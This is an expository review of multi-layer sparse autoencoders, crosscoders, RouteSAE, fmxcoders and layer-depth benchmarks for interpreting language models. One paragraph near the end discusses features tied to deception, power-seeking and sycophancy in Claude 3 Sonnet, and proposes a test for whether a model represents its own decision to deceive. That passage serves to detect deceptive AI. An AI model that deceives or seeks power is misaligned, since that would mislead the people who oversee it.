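The real MLSAEs looked much more like the negative control. Their cosines were slightly higher overall than those of random directions, with somewhat heavier tails, but far fewer pairs had high cosines than in the positive control. In Pythia-70M, the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.275, compared with roughly 0.18 for random directions. So the dictionaries are not made up largely of near-copies of the same directions.

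This check can miss duplicates when a feature's direction changes between layers. If the direction stays the same, a single latent can serve all the layers, so training is unlikely to produce copies. Copies become useful when the direction changes, and the more it changes, the lower the cosine between them. Two latents for the same feature at layers 2 and 20 could even be at right angles, and the test would count them as unrelated. Ruling out such duplicates would require comparing what the latents fire on, for example by looking for pairs that respond to the same words at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to reduce the differences in direction by translating each layer's activations into a more similar basis before encoding them, but this didn't obviously make latents fire at more layers.

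### Letting a router choose the layer

An MLSAE reads every layer at every token, whether or not anything interesting happens there. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed RouteSAE, which also has one dictionary for many layers but reads only one layer per token, chosen by a small component called the router.

For each token, the router adds up the residual-stream vectors from all candidate layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax:

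$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}} \sum_i x_i\Big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i p_i, \qquad x_{\text{route}} = p_{i^*}\, x_{i^*}$$

The SAE then encodes and reconstructs $x_{\text{route}}$. With three layers and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the SAE receives the first layer's vector multiplied by 0.67. Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so multiplying by the probability gives the router a gradient and lets it train together with the SAE. The router adds fewer than 20,000 weights to an SAE with about 67 million.

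Because Shi and colleagues multiply by the probability and train on plain squared error, halving $p_{i^*}$ cuts the error to roughly a quarter without making the reconstruction proportionally better. Training therefore favours a router that spreads its probability over many layers, whatever the layers contain. Dividing the error by the variance of the routed vector, similar to the MLSAE's loss, should fix this.

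Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. The router could choose among layers 3 to 11, and the dictionary had 16,384 latents. The main baseline was a TopK SAE of the same size at layer 11. They trained all the SAEs on about 100 million tokens. At a sparsity of 64, they report that RouteSAE had 22.5 percent more interpretable features than the baseline and a 22.3 percent higher interpretability score.

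An "interpretable feature" here is a latent whose activation exceeds 15 in at least four of the contexts the researchers kept from 10 million tokens of test text. More than 4,000 RouteSAE latents and more than 3,000 TopK SAE latents pass this filter, but nobody has judged their meaning at that point. A fixed threshold also favours methods that produce larger activations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their crosscoder, which kept only about 200 latents.

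GPT-4o scored interpretability by rating 100 of each SAE's surviving latents from 1 to 5 on how consistent their contexts were. RouteSAE stayed above 4.4 at every sparsity level, while the TopK SAE fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as the number of active latents grew. People who rated 100 of RouteSAE's latents mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues call the scores only indicative because the samples are small.

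I find the random-routing baseline more informative than the main results. It gives every layer the same weight, so it doesn't learn which layers to read. Random routing sometimes yields more latents that pass the filter than RouteSAE does, though the number drops faster as sparsity is relaxed. The latents from random routing also score higher than those of the TopK SAE. Much of the gain in interpretability therefore seems to come from simply reading several layers, which an MLSAE also does. Shi and colleagues didn't include an MLSAE among their baselines, so it's unknown whether the router would beat one.

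The learned router clearly improves reconstruction, with a normalised error of about 0.18 compared with 0.25 for random routing. The TopK SAE's error is lower, at 0.15, but it has only one layer to model. When the reconstruction replaces the real activations, RouteSAE disturbs Llama's predictions less than the TopK SAE does. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that it is best to intervene at the layer where a feature is most active. But the two methods replace activations at different layers, and errors affect predictions less at some layers than at others, so part of RouteSAE's advantage may come from the choice of layer rather than the SAE itself.

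RouteSAE's router used the shallowest and deepest layers in its range more than those in between. Latents from shallow layers include one for the word "Olympics" and its variants, and those from deeper layers include one for phrases like "do everything in my power". Both work for steering. For example, setting the Olympics latent's activation to 20 made Llama write about the Olympics whatever the question was.

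RouteSAE can find more features with one dictionary, but it lacks the main attraction of the MLSAE, which is the ability to follow a feature across layers. It encodes each token at only one layer, so its ordinary output doesn't show whether the same latent is active at other layers. Shi and colleagues also tried feeding the SAE a weighted sum of all the layers' activations, which might have captured features spread across several layers, but they saw no clear benefit.

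### Work from 2026

The closest successor to RouteSAE is *ScopeSAE* (2026), which uses the same Llama model and range of layers, with RouteSAE and a crosscoder as baselines. It also investigates an odd effect in which the reconstruction does better than the original activations. Lawson and colleagues found a similar effect with one MLSAE variant for Pythia-160M, where inserting the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.08. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a reconstruction is faithful, since a faithful one would leave the loss unchanged.

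*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's. It reports closer correspondence between adjacent layers than its baselines across eight language models. *SharedSAE* (2026) shares one dictionary between different language models instead of between layers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder to handle differences in width and architecture.

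*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) provides some evidence that layers share directions, using a dictionary that required no training. It takes the directions from a language model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. It uses these same directions at four layers and compares them with the Gemma Scope SAE trained for each layer. When a classifier could use only a few dictionary entries, the untrained dictionary's accuracy above chance was 92 to 100 percent of the SAEs'. It did worst at layer 5, the earliest of the four, where the gap grew as the classifier used more entries. Classifying text is much easier than reconstructing activations, so this doesn't show that one dictionary can replace a separate one for every layer. But it does suggest that much of what the later layers represent can be read along fixed directions, and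 that a shared dictionary is most likely to work poorly at the early layers.

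## One set of latents that spans several layers

A single MLSAE latent can't represent a feature whose direction changes between layers. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in October 2024, gives each latent a separate direction at every layer but one activation per token, shared across layers.

MLSAEs and crosscoders differ in what makes a feature at layer 5 the same as a feature at layer 9. In an MLSAE, as in the BERT dictionary of Yun and colleagues, the two must point in the same direction, whereas in a crosscoder they must be active on the same tokens.

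### How a crosscoder works

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

Each layer has its own weight matrices, but all layers share the same latents $z$. Summing the layers' contributions is equivalent to concatenating their activation vectors and multiplying the result by one wide matrix, so a crosscoder is in effect an SAE on concatenated activations.

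The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^{\ell}\|_2$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is the direction of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. Suppose a latent has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 at each of four layers. Its penalty is $12\lambda$, which is what four per-layer SAEs would pay for four separate latents with the same activation. Merging the four into one saves latents but doesn't reduce the penalty.

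The penalty could instead use the length of the four directions joined into a single vector. That length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so the penalty would be only $6\lambda$, and merging would lower the loss. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs and helps uncover latents specific to one layer. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes the same effect in crosscoders that read two models, where the sum, unlike the joint length, encourages latents that belong to only one model. However, the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents across the whole model.

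To see how a crosscoder handles rotation, suppose one feature marks text inside quotation marks, another marks French text, and layer 9 turns both by 90 degrees:

| Active feature | Stream after layer 8 | Stream after layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| French | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The crosscoder's quotation latent can have encoder weights $(0.5, 0)$ at layer 8 and $(0, 0.5)$ at layer 9, with decoder weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If the quotation feature has strength 2, the stream is $(2, 0)$ at layer 8 and $(0, 2)$ at layer 9. The latent's activation is 1 + 1 = 2, and the decoder reconstructs both vectors exactly. On French text the activation is zero. A second latent reconstructs the French feature in the same way.

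An MLSAE receives these vectors as separate examples. They point in three different directions, so the MLSAE needs three latents for two features. The latent for $(0, 1)$ fires on French at layer 8 and on quotations at layer 9. The quotation feature therefore moves from one latent to another between the layers, and anyone following it still faces the matching problem.

Real features seem to change direction from layer to layer. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained, most latents' directions drift substantially across layers, even between layers where the latent remains strong, though they are much more stable than chance would predict.

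A crosscoder can also combine parts of a feature that are written by several layers. In the earlier toy case, layers 5 and 6 each write part of a sarcasm feature. Layer 5's output alone doesn't distinguish sarcasm from dates, and layer 6's doesn't distinguish it from code comments. A crosscoder latent that reads both outputs can have weights $(1, 0)$ at layer 5 and $(0, 1)$ at layer 6. The contributions sum to 1 + 1 = 2 for sarcasm, 1 − 1 = 0 for dates and −1 + 1 = 0 for code comments, so only sarcasm activates the latent.

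### Which layers a latent may read and write

The basic design is called acausal, because a latent can use information from layer 20 to reconstruct layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues also tried versions that restrict each latent:

| Variant | A latent reads | A latent reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | The stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |
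| Convolutional | A window of $K$ neighbouring layers | The same window |
| Pre/post-MLP | The stream before one MLP | That stream and the MLP's output |

Papers use the term "causal crosscoder" in different ways. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the current layer and earlier ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the term to crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones.

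Causal versions are mainly useful for tracing circuits. Suppose a latent that reads layer 1 reconstructs every later layer, and its contribution at layer 10 strongly activates a second latent there. A researcher can then draw one arrow from the first latent to the second. With per-layer SAEs, the same influence would pass through a chain of near-identical latents in the layers between them.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut's causal account probably differs from what the model does. For example, if layer 4 erased the feature and layer 6 computed it again, the direct arrow would omit both steps. They found that weakly and strictly causal crosscoders both helped simplify their graphs, but they consider how to validate the results an open question. Strictly causal crosscoders also can't capture what attention layers compute, so a complete circuit needs another way to account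 for attention.

Restricting what a latent reads also removes part of the original reason for using latents that span several layers. A weakly causal latent that reads only layer 5's output would again fail to distinguish sarcasm from dates, and one that reads the residual stream after layer 6 has no advantage in this example over an ordinary SAE at that layer.

Weakly causal crosscoders used training compute slightly less efficiently than per-layer SAEs and slightly more efficiently than acausal crosscoders. They needed three to four times as many latents as an acausal crosscoder to perform as well. Lindsey and colleagues measured this with a simple implementation and think faster code for sparse decoders might let weakly causal crosscoders beat per-layer SAEs on compute efficiency.

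No window size gave the convolutional version an unusually good trade-off between loss and compute. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all of them, and a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller acausal one trained with the same compute. This was disappointing because the hope was that a modest window would capture most of the shared structure with a fraction of the compute.

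The pre/post-MLP version separates the features an MLP passes on from those it creates. When Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each latent's two directions, the latents fell into three clear groups: present only before the MLP, shared, and present only in its output. One of the output-only latents fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs are latents for the individual words. For the shared latents, the directions before and after the MLP were weakly positively correlated on average. So MLPs seem to pass on many features without changing their meaning but write them along a different direction, which may be one cause of the drift.

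### The comparison with per-layer SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether crosscoders find real cross-layer structure by training an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and comparing it with 18 separately trained SAEs. They scaled each layer's activations so every layer counted about equally, kept $\lambda$ fixed, and varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best combination at each compute budget.

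With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the per-layer SAEs. This suggests that the layers share a lot of structure, since the crosscoder can use one latent where the SAEs need several, leaving more latents for other features. But the crosscoder takes more compute to train. If it has 18,000 latents and each of 18 SAEs has 1,000, a training step takes 18 times as much compute as a step for all the SAEs together, because every crosscoder latent reads from and writes to all 18 layers.

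With the same training compute, the SAEs reached a lower loss than the crosscoder. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. The compute needed to train a crosscoder with 18,000 latents is enough to train 18 SAEs with 18,000 latents each for the same number of steps, and the extra latents more than make up for the duplicates among them.

Both results use a loss that penalizes a latent separately for every layer it writes to, so they measure how well a dictionary describes one layer at a time. To measure how concisely a dictionary describes the whole model, Lindsey and colleagues also compared the total reconstruction error with the number of active latents, adding up the active latents of all 18 SAEs. The crosscoder did far better on this measure, even at equal training compute.

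Some of that advantage comes from how features are counted. A feature that lasts through all 18 layers counts 18 times in the SAEs and once in the crosscoder, although the crosscoder latent still has 18 directions. Counting it once is fair if the latent means the same thing at every layer, because people then only have to understand it once. Clustering the SAEs' latents after training could in principle reduce the count in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random, and the mismatches between SAEs trained with different seeds support this.

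This comparison therefore favours per-layer SAEs for describing individual layers as well as possible on a limited budget, and the crosscoder for a compact account of the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting, and did not evaluate interpretability systematically. Their impression was that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents.

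### Separate examples or one long vector?

Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design, which they call "feature-stacked", before they settled on the MLSAE. Feature-stacking joins the vectors from all layers into one, so Pythia-70M's six layers of 512 dimensions become a vector of 3,072. The MLSAE is "data-stacked", with each layer's vector as a separate example. They accept that feature-stacking might capture cross-layer superposition better, but gave it up for three reasons.

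Their main objection is that a single set of activations describes every layer, so one can't plot how a latent's activation changes from layer to layer, as one can with an MLSAE.

A practical difficulty with acausal crosscoders is that they can compute their latents only after the model has run through every layer. Measuring the loss increase at layer 3, for example, requires running the model to the end, computing the latents, and then running the model again with the reconstruction inserted.

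Lawson and colleagues also doubt that early and late layers should share one set of latents. Early layers mostly represent the token itself and its position, while later layers can represent complex properties of the surrounding text, so the early and late vectors at one token position may have little in common.

Weakly causal crosscoders largely solve the practical difficulty, because each latent reads only one layer and its activation can be computed as soon as the model reaches that layer. The doubt about early and late layers is also less serious, because a latent's decoder vector can be close to zero at layers where the latent has no role, so a crosscoder doesn't have to merge unrelated information. However, a crosscoder has only $k$ active latents per token to represent all the layers together, while an MLSAE can use $k$ different latents at each layer.

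Lindsey and colleagues answer the main objection by using the length of a latent's decoder direction at each layer to measure its strength there. Most latents peak at one layer and fade on either side, and many are substantial at most or all layers. The lengths show where a latent usually matters, but they are fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every token.

The quotation latent from the earlier example shows what this leaves out:

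| What happens at this token | Stream after layer 8 | Stream after layer 9 | Latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature persists at strength 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Layer 9 erases a feature of strength 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Layer 9 creates a feature of strength 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

The activation is 1 in all three cases, so the crosscoder reconstructs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each time. The decoder lengths are also equal, which suggests persistence even when the feature was present at only one layer. An MLSAE would show the difference, but it needs two latents to do so. Training could give the crosscoder extra latents for erasure and creation, but that would again divide the feature among several latents.

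One could try to recover the missing information from the encoder by looking at how much each layer contributed to the sum for this token. In the example, the contributions are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first case, 1 and 0 in the second, and 0 and 1 in the third. This works here because the latent happens to read both layers equally. But training only rewards a useful total, so another latent may read only layer 8 even when the feature is present at both layers.

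Intervening on a latent is awkward for a related reason. Suppose layer 9 rotates whatever quotation feature it receives. Subtracting $(2, 0)$ from the stream at layer 8 then removes the feature from layer 9 as well. Subtracting the latent's layer 9 contribution too would leave $(0, -2)$, the opposite of the feature, at layer 9. A researcher therefore has to choose which layers to intervene at, since the latent's single activation doesn't determine this.

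Some applications need one set of latents for all layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses acausal crosscoders in work on compact proofs, which are short formal guarantees about a model's performance based on an explanation of its internals. The link it draws between crosscoders and proofs requires a single set of latents.

### Later crosscoders

One code can reconstruct some layers much better than others. A small example from March 2025 is a set of acausal crosscoders for TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoders read the embeddings and the residual stream after each layer. They have 3,072 latents, of which 14 to 17 are active on an average token. The FVU ranges from 0.13 to 0.21 between crosscoders, but within each one it is about four times as high at the last layer as at the first. Bloom's separate SAEs for GPT-2 also explained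 less of the variance at later layers, so sharing a code may not be the cause.

Gemma Scope 2 includes weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3. Each reads only four layers, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through the model. The crosscoders have between 64K and 1M latents and an L0 of 50 or 150. For the two smallest models, McDougall and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on every layer. On a test prompt, these produced circuit graphs with fewer nodes and edges than single-layer transcoders, in line with Anthropic's earlier findings.

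To save training time, McDougall and colleagues initialize each crosscoder with the latents of single-layer SAEs, after removing duplicates. They begin with a high L0 and lower it to the target over 50,000 steps. By the end of training, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values. They take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what the crosscoder needs. It could also mean that training tends to stay near its starting point. A comparison with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

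*fmxcoders* is more critical of the standard crosscoder. It compares the lengths of a latent's directions with how much the latent depends on each layer's input. To measure dependence, one sets the input from layer $\ell$ to zero and records $S_i^\ell$, the average relative change in the activation of latent $i$. The latent's functional coherence is

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

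The coherence is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and $L$ if it depends on all $L$ layers equally. If removing one layer lowers the activation by 80 percent, removing either of two others lowers it by 40 percent, and removing any of the rest has no effect, the coherence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4)/0.8 = 2. The paper also applies this formula to decoder lengths and calls the result norm coherence.

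In a crosscoder on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. The typical latent writes to nearly all the layers and reads from about two. *fmxcoders* treats this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. That goes a bit far, because a latent needs only one layer to detect a feature that is present at all eight. A weakly causal latent reads from one layer by design, so its functional coherence is always 1, however many layers the feature spans. But the result does show that an acausal latent's decoder lengths are a poor indicator of where it gets its information.

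The paper proposes two changes. In a standard crosscoder, a latent's weights at different layers are independent of one another. An fmxcoder instead builds all the weights from three smaller, shared sets of matrices, one for the dimensions of the stream, one for the latents and one for the layers:

$$W_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_\ell\big)$$

where $j$ is a dimension, $i$ a latent and $\ell$ a layer. Adjusting a latent at one layer therefore affects it at the others. The second change is masking: during training, each layer's input is zeroed with a probability of 5 percent, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct every layer. A latent that reads only one layer does badly whenever that layer is missing.

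All the dictionaries in the comparison have 16,384 latents, and the crosscoders keep 64 active per token. The scores are F1, averaged over six text-classification tasks:

| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
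| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder also reconstructed worse than the SAEs on all four models. On Gemma, it explained 78.1 percent of the variance, compared with 87.0 percent for the SAEs and 86.3 percent for the fmxcoder without masking. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result at equal dictionary size. If each of eight layers has an SAE as wide as the crosscoder, the SAEs have eight times as many latents in total. That is closer to Anthropic's comparison at equal compute, where the crosscoder also did worse.

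The improvement seems to come from sharing weights, not from making latents depend on more layers. On Pythia-410M, sharing weights raised the F1 score from 47.4 to 74.3 but left functional coherence at about 2. Masking then doubled functional coherence and lowered the F1 score to 68.1. Masking may still make the latents easier to understand. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, a latent for American states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while latents for digits and closing brackets had values of 1.0. GPT-4o mini judged 3,319 of that fmxcoder's latents to represent a meaningful concept, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder, although this judge isn't always reliable, according to the paper. The results come from single training runs, and nobody has tested the method on all of a model's layers.

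*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* describes a compromise that keeps a separate code for each layer. The dictionary at layer 8 decodes its latents into a prediction of the residual stream at layer 9. The layer 9 encoder is applied to this prediction, and training makes the resulting latent activations match those it computes from the real stream. A researcher can see each latent's activation at its own layer, as Lawson and colleagues wanted, and can multiply the layer 8 decoder by the layer 9 encoder to find which layer 9 latents are likely to follow from a given layer 8 latent.

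This method beat seven baselines, including crosscoders, on links between adjacent layers, and took about 1.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs. The closer links are weak evidence on their own because the method's training objective is very similar to what these measures test. The paper therefore relies mainly on steering and on removing latents to see how the model's output changes.

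## What a dictionary at one layer misses

Training dictionaries at many layers is worthwhile only if a single well-placed dictionary misses something that matters. Some gaps follow from how the residual stream works, since an SAE at layer $\ell$ can't represent what later layers add or what earlier layers wrote and then cancelled. If layer 3 writes $(2, 0)$ and layer 9 adds $(-2, 1)$, their combined contribution at layer 12 is $(0, 1)$, so an SAE there has no $(2, 0)$ to reconstruct, however wide it is.

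The later layers compute their outputs from the streams at layer $\ell$, so the information needed for every later feature is already there, at this token or an earlier one. But the feature may not yet have its own direction. Suppose layer 12 represents a speaker's tone (positive or negative) along one axis and the event described (good or bad) along another, and layer 15 computes whether the two disagree, as they do in sarcasm. No single direction at layer 12 separates disagreement from agreement, because a cheerful remark about a disaster and a gloomy one about a success both count as disagreement. After layer 15 adds its result to the stream along a new direction, a single latent can represent the disagreement.

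The share of a model's features found at any one layer depends on how many layers each feature lasts. Suppose each feature in a 24-layer model lasts six layers and is equally likely to start at any layer from 1 to 19. Layer 12 then contains the features that start at layers 7 to 12, which are 6 of the 19 starting points, or 32 percent. Every layer from 6 to 19 contains the same share, so a middle layer has no advantage over the others in that range. If each feature instead lasts 18 layers, it has to start between layers 1 and 7, and layer 12 contains all of them. The case for a single middle layer therefore depends on most features lasting for many layers.

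Some features form in later layers. In the BERT dictionary of Yun and colleagues, for example, the direction for unit conversions picked them out only after layer 6 of 12. A dictionary trained only at layer 6 would probably have missed this pattern, unless BERT already represents it there along some other direction.

### Using a dictionary at the wrong layer

Training an SAE on one layer and applying it to another is one way to measure how much the layers differ. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments of this kind by Ghilardi and others. SAEs transferred to both earlier and later layers, but reconstruction got worse as the layers got farther apart. The decline tracked the layers' angular distance, which is the angle between their activation vectors.

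The angle matters because a latent responds to the part of a vector that lies along its encoder direction. A feature of strength 2 that lies along this direction gives the latent an input of 2. If the feature has turned by 60 degrees at the new layer, the input is only 1, and the latent may not fire under a TopK rule.

A failed transfer can therefore exaggerate what a single layer misses. A layer 12 dictionary may do badly at layer 20 because layer 20 contains new features, or because the directions of the old features have rotated. In the second case the dictionary has missed nothing, since it already has a latent for each of those features at layer 12. The regressions of Poduval and colleagues, which predict later layers from earlier ones, are a fairer guide because they allow for rotation. Any new features would be in the part the regressions couldn't predict, but the variance of that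 part doesn't show how many there are or whether they matter.

Researchers have also used transfer to reduce training compute, by starting one layer's SAE from the weights of another's. When this works, it shows that the two layers share structure. The fine-tuned SAE is still a second dictionary with its own latents, so it doesn't extend the original dictionary's coverage.

A dictionary trained on a middle layer is unlikely to be much use at the last layer, which seems to be a special case. Ghilardi and colleagues trained SAEs on groups of layers in three Pythia models and left the last layer out of every group because its reconstruction errors consistently followed a different pattern.

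### The same tests at different depths

Reconstruction doesn't show whether a dictionary is useful, so it is better to compare layers on tasks. The standard benchmark, *SAEBench*, is of limited help because it covers only one layer in each model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types for it, all at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Their rankings show which type of SAE works best near the middle of a small model, but the same ranking may not hold elsewhere.

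Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, ran four groups of SAEBench tests on Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to know what happens to an SAE when someone prunes the model (sets some of its weights to zero to save compute). Their results for the unpruned model also provide a comparison of depths:

| Gemma 2 2B, unpruned | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–25 |
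|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.8% | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Fraction of loss recovered | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 12.1% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.171 | 0.305 | 0.389 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.068 |

Absorption measures holes in a latent's coverage. A latent for words starting with S, for example, may fail to fire on "short" because a latent for that particular word has taken over the job. Spurious correlation removal turns the SHIFT method of Marks and colleagues into a score. The test removes the ten latents most relevant to the misleading attribute, such as gender, and computes

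$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is a classifier's accuracy. A score of 0.305 means that the edit closed about 30 percent of the gap between the biased classifier and one trained without the bias. Targeted perturbation checks that such edits affect only the intended concept.

The middle layers aren't clearly best on any measure. Early layers are easiest to reconstruct, and late layers are best for removing a concept with a few latents. The early and middle layers tie on absorption, but when Gupte and colleagues count only full absorption, the early layers do best, at 3.5 percent compared with 5.9 in the middle and 13.7 in the late layers. Layers after the middle are therefore probably better for editing a concept out of Gemma, but the late layers are a poor choice when a latent must fire every time its concept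 appears. The absorption test uses only first letters, though, and spelling may be a poor stand-in for the concepts that late layers represent.

These differences may not be due to depth alone. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their tests correlate strongly with sparsity, and the sparsity (L0) of the Gemma Scope SAEs varies from layer to layer. Random variation is probably a smaller problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated several tests on one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 with five random seeds. The accuracy of a classifier using one latent averaged 0.763, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The success score for changing facts by editing latents, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, averaged 0.655, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Noise of that size couldn't explain the rise in spurious correlation removal from 0.171 to 0.389.

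Middle-layer dictionaries also hold up poorly when the model is pruned. When Gupte and colleagues removed the half of the weights closest to zero, the score for spurious correlation removal fell by 57 percent in the middle layers, compared with 34 percent in the early layers and 18 percent in the late ones. The score for targeted perturbation fell by about 80 percent in both the middle and late layers. A pruning method that also uses the activations did much less damage, lowering the middle-layer score for spurious correlation removal by 21 percent. A middle-layer dictionary should therefore be tested again before it is reused on a compressed model.

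Comparisons between types of SAE can also depend on the layer. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new design at layers 12 and 20, using dictionaries with 16K latents and $k$ of 40 or 80. The design beat the available baselines in SAEBench's probing test at both layers. But a variant that reshapes the activations before encoding them was consistently better than the plain version only at layer 12 with $k = 80$. Testing only that setting would have overstated how much the reshaping helps.

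### Tasks that favour the middle

The best evidence for using a middle layer comes from ordinary probes, which are classifiers trained on activations without an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, using the activations at the last token of each text. The tasks included whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a historical figure was a politician, and whether a piece of code is in Python. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the probes did best at layer 20.

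This is good evidence for someone who has to choose one layer before knowing the task, but it is an average over tasks, and the best layer for a particular task can be far from layer 20. Reading only the last token may also favour layers where attention has already moved the relevant information to that token.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tried to make a model forget hazardous biology while keeping the rest of its knowledge. To choose a layer for the SAE, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find where they affect the answer. Patching on a selection of multiple-choice questions led them to layer 9 of Gemma 2B's chat version, halfway through its 18 layers, where they trained an SAE with 16K latents and an L0 of 20. Patching doesn't need an SAE, so researchers can do it before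 training one.

Other tasks depend less on depth. Suresh and colleagues recommend middle-to-late layers for fine-tuning, but their detector of unfamiliar inputs gave consistent results at every layer.

The evidence on steering is harder to interpret. Laptev and colleagues got better results from steering at several layers, which could mean that steering at any single layer leaves part of a topic untouched. But they also adjusted more latents, which could explain the improvement instead. A clean test would steer one concept with one latent at each depth, using SAEs of the same type and sparsity, and measure both the effect and how coherent the text remains.

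Depth might matter most for safety-relevant behaviour. At the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities, and manipulating them changed the model's output. They also caution that knowing about lies is different from lying. The middle layer may well represent deception as a topic, while a later layer represents the model's decision to deceive. Since they trained no comparable dictionary at another depth, their results can't show whether a later layer has such a feature. One could test this by training the same kind of SAE at several depths and measuring how well the latents at each depth separate the model's own honest answers from its deceptive ones.

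### Why a latent may be missing

When a researcher can't find a latent for a feature, there are three possible explanations. The feature may be absent from that layer, in which case finding it requires a dictionary at another layer. It may be present but not learned by the dictionary, which calls for a better dictionary at the same layer. Or it may be spread over the outputs of several layers, which calls for a dictionary placed after the last of those layers or one that reads them together.

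A probe on the original activations $x$ can distinguish a feature the dictionary failed to learn from one that is absent at that layer. If the probe detects the concept but no small set of latents does, $x$ contains the information, but the dictionary failed to isolate it. Since $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the error $\epsilon$ can also be probed separately. If a probe works on $\epsilon$ but not on $\hat{x}$, the SAE has dropped the concept. If a probe works on $\hat{x}$, the concept is probably there but divided among many latents.

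Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that dictionaries fail to isolate many features even at a good layer. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and compared them with ordinary probes on the same activations. The latent-based probes did worse on average under normal conditions, and also when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from it. When they used validation data to choose the best method for each task, they selected a latent-based probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks under normal conditions, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average score. Part of the gap may arise because the latent-based probes use so few latents, while the ordinary probes use the whole activation vector.

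Making the dictionary wider hardly helped on these tasks, but allowing more active latents per token did. Many of the 113 tasks concern common properties, and a dictionary of 16K latents may already have latents for those. Width is more likely to be the problem when a rare concept has no latent, since Anthropic found that rare concepts need wide dictionaries.

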